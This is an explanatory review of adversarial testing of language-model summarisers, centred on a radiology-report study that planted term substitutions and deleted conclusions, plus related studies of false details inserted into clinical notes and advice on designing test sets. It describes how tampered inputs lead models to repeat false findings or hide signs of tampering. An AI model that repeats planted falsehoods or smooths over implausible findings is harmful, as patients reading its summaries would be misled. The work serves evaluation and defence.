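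Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this risk is real. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defending classifiers against small, harmless changes to images made them worse at recognising small changes that altered the correct label.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, randomly replacing words with synonyms during training. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which aim to change the correct answer while the model's answer stays the same, rose from 56% to 63%. Training on both synonyms and antonyms reduced the antonym rate to about 34%, with the synonym rate at about 26%.

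### Changing radiology reports on purpose

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite the impression, the part of a radiology report that gives the main conclusions, in language a patient can understand. They changed clinical facts in the input and checked whether the models' summaries reflected the changes.

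The researchers altered 13,801 reports on CT and MRI scans in two ways:

- **Term substitution** replaced words with alternatives that change the meaning, such as "severe" for "mild", or "adenocarcinoma" (a cancer) for "adenoma" (a benign tumour). A dictionary of 247 terms, which a radiologist had checked, covered pathology, findings, anatomy, location, descriptors, study types and expressions of confidence. The researchers also changed measurements. Level 1 changed one term, level 2 up to four and level 3 up to 16.
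- **Impression removal** deleted the numbered conclusion with the most medical keywords at level 1, and up to three conclusions at level 2. If a report had only one conclusion, it deleted sentences or a keyword instead.

Six models summarised 300 of the reports using both a detailed prompt and a one-sentence prompt, which gave 18,000 pairs of original and attacked summaries. GPT-5 judged whether each attacked summary preserved the unaltered facts, reflected the edits, kept the stated degree of certainty and added no unsupported findings, details or recommendations.

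The table gives the results for three models, with the detailed prompt first and the short prompt second.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved unaltered facts, substitution | 85.1%, 85.9% | 75.6%, 70.3% | 67.0%, 71.3% |
| Preserved unaltered facts, removal | 94.2%, 95.0% | 91.3%, 88.3% | 83.2%, 87.0% |
| Hallucinated, substitution | 28.1%, 30.1% | 35.3%, 36.4% | 41.9%, 41.4% |

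The two smallest models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, preserved the unaltered facts in fewer than half of their summaries after substitutions and hallucinated in 61% to 71%. GPT-5-mini kept the right degree of certainty in about 85% of summaries after substitutions and 89% to 90% after removals.

With the detailed prompt, GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the substitutions in 39.9% of cases, partly in 42.0% and not at all in 18.1%. They fully reflected removals in 89.8% of cases, which is unsurprising because a model can hardly report a conclusion that is missing from its input. Across all six models, the odds that a summary reflected at least some of the substitutions were 13.6 times as high at level 3 as at level 1, but the odds that it reflected all of them were only 0.55 times as high. When there are up to 16 changes, a summary can easily include one of them, but including them all is hard.

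GPT-5-mini missed 23.7% of changes to anatomy, 22.3% of changes to confidence terms and 21.2% of changes to descriptors, but only 8.1% of changes to pathology. It missed 24 of 46 changes involving the word "suspicious".

A summary can count as a miss because it omits the changed detail, even if it doesn't state the old one. In one report, the enlargement of some lymph nodes changed from "mild" to "marked", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", which is true of both versions. Leaving out the severity could matter to a patient, but it is a different error from still writing "mild", and the miss rates combine the two.

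The study scored only the summaries of altered reports, so its hallucination rates have no baseline. Each model ran once per report at a temperature of 0.8 or 1.0, and some unsupported details might have appeared even if the reports had not been altered. Of the 100 hallucinations the researchers classified, 45 were recommendations for follow-up, two were invented pathology and none were invented anatomy.

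Two radiologists also rated 105 of the cases. GPT-5's overall agreement with them, measured by macro-F1, was 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.53 between the radiologists. These scores are close to the 0.5 or so expected from two raters who answer yes or no at random and say "yes" as often as each other. On the three yes-or-no measures, agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.59. On whether a summary reflected the edits, which had three possible answers and so a chance level of about 0.33, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.61. The results on whether summaries reflected the edits are therefore the best supported.

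Paschali and colleagues repeated the scoring with MedGemma as the judge and described the rankings as consistent. But MedGemma ranked itself first and placed Qwen 3 among the best models at preserving facts, whereas GPT-5 had placed it near the bottom.

### Faithful or failing to notice

Paschali and colleagues think a summary should reflect changes made to the report, because a summary that drops a word such as "severe" can mislead a patient about how urgent a finding is. A model that silently corrected reports might also overwrite a rare but real diagnosis.

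Some substitutions, mainly in pathology and anatomy, were meant to imitate dictation errors and other unlikely text. A careful reader might question a report with 16 such changes. Neither prompt included an instruction to point out anything implausible, and the judge might have counted advice to check the report with a doctor as an unsupported recommendation. A high rate of changes carried into the summaries therefore shows that a model follows its source, but not whether it could detect the errors.

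Other medical studies count the same behaviour as a failure. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test in which researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had a model reword a passage in a patient's record and add an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. They then compared summaries of the record with and without the addition. The added diagnosis appeared in the summary in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The summaries almost always described it as possible, as the record did, so they were faithful to their source. But a clinician judged that five of seven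 genuine examples could lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

Models often fail to notice planted errors even when asked to look for them. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) put one error into each of 1,024 versions of radiology reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors overall, but only 34% to 48% of physiologically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. Every report contained an error, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

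Instructions also affect how often models elaborate on false information. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted a false detail in each of 300 invented patient cases. Six models elaborated on the false detail 66% of the time without a prompt designed to reduce such errors, and 44% of the time with one.

If an attack changes "mild" to "severe" in a report and nothing else in the report conflicts with it, no reader could detect the change, and the summary should say "severe". If the change makes the report contradict itself or describe something impossible, the best summary would point out the problem. In both cases, the summary should reflect what a careful reader would conclude from the altered report alone.

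### Testing for both failures

A test set could pair two edits to each document, one that rewords a fact and one that changes it. The edits should be about the same size, so that comparing them isolates the effect of changing the fact. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may have been sensitivity to any edit.

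A fact-changing edit should also meet the conditions in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026): the replacement must change the claim, keep the same type of information and grammatical form, and remain plausible in context. For example, "nearly three quarters" of schools can become "nearly two thirds". For summarisation, the fact should also be one that the summary ought to include, because otherwise an unchanged summary would be correct. Implausible changes need a separate set with instructions that state whether to flag them. That set should also include some unaltered documents to reveal false alarms.

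Each altered document also needs its own list of correct facts, because the old reference summary may now be wrong. Evaluators could then record whether the summary states the new fact, the old one, a different one or none, and whether the other facts are still correct. One radiology summary correctly changed blood clots in both lungs to clots in one lung, but placed them in the airways instead of the blood vessels.

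This list is still needed with Michel and colleagues' criterion, which scores the new summary against the old reference. A summary that correctly reports a changed death toll therefore loses points and can count as damaged.

Automatic scores need the same paraphrase control. Karkehabadi and colleagues detect omissions by measuring how much less probable a summary becomes when a fact in the source changes. Given two summaries, only one of which included the fact, their method identified the one that omitted it in 76% to 83% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When they subtracted the effect of rewording alone, accuracy fell to between 59% and 62%.

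Results for rewordings and fact changes should be reported together, because a program that wrote the same summary for every document would never fail the rewording test. If a summariser handles 90% of rewordings and 70% of fact changes correctly, it could handle both correctly for as few as 60% of the documents.

### When the attacker changes the facts

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers who must preserve the content of a given input from those who can submit any input that contains the content they want. Changing a death toll from 12 to 120 does not preserve the content. If the summary then reports 120 deaths, the summariser has not failed, because that is the figure in the falsified source.

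The harm can still be serious, particularly for people who read only the summary. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues warn that criminals could insert false findings into radiology reports to profit from unnecessary tests. Limiting who can edit a document, keeping a verified original and checking the document against other sources would address the tampering itself. Training the summariser to ignore such changes could also make it ignore genuine corrections.

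A summariser may still help this attacker by removing signs of tampering. A doctor who read "metal calcifications" in a report would probably stop and check it, but a patient whose plain-language summary mentioned only "hardened deposits" would have no reason to question it.
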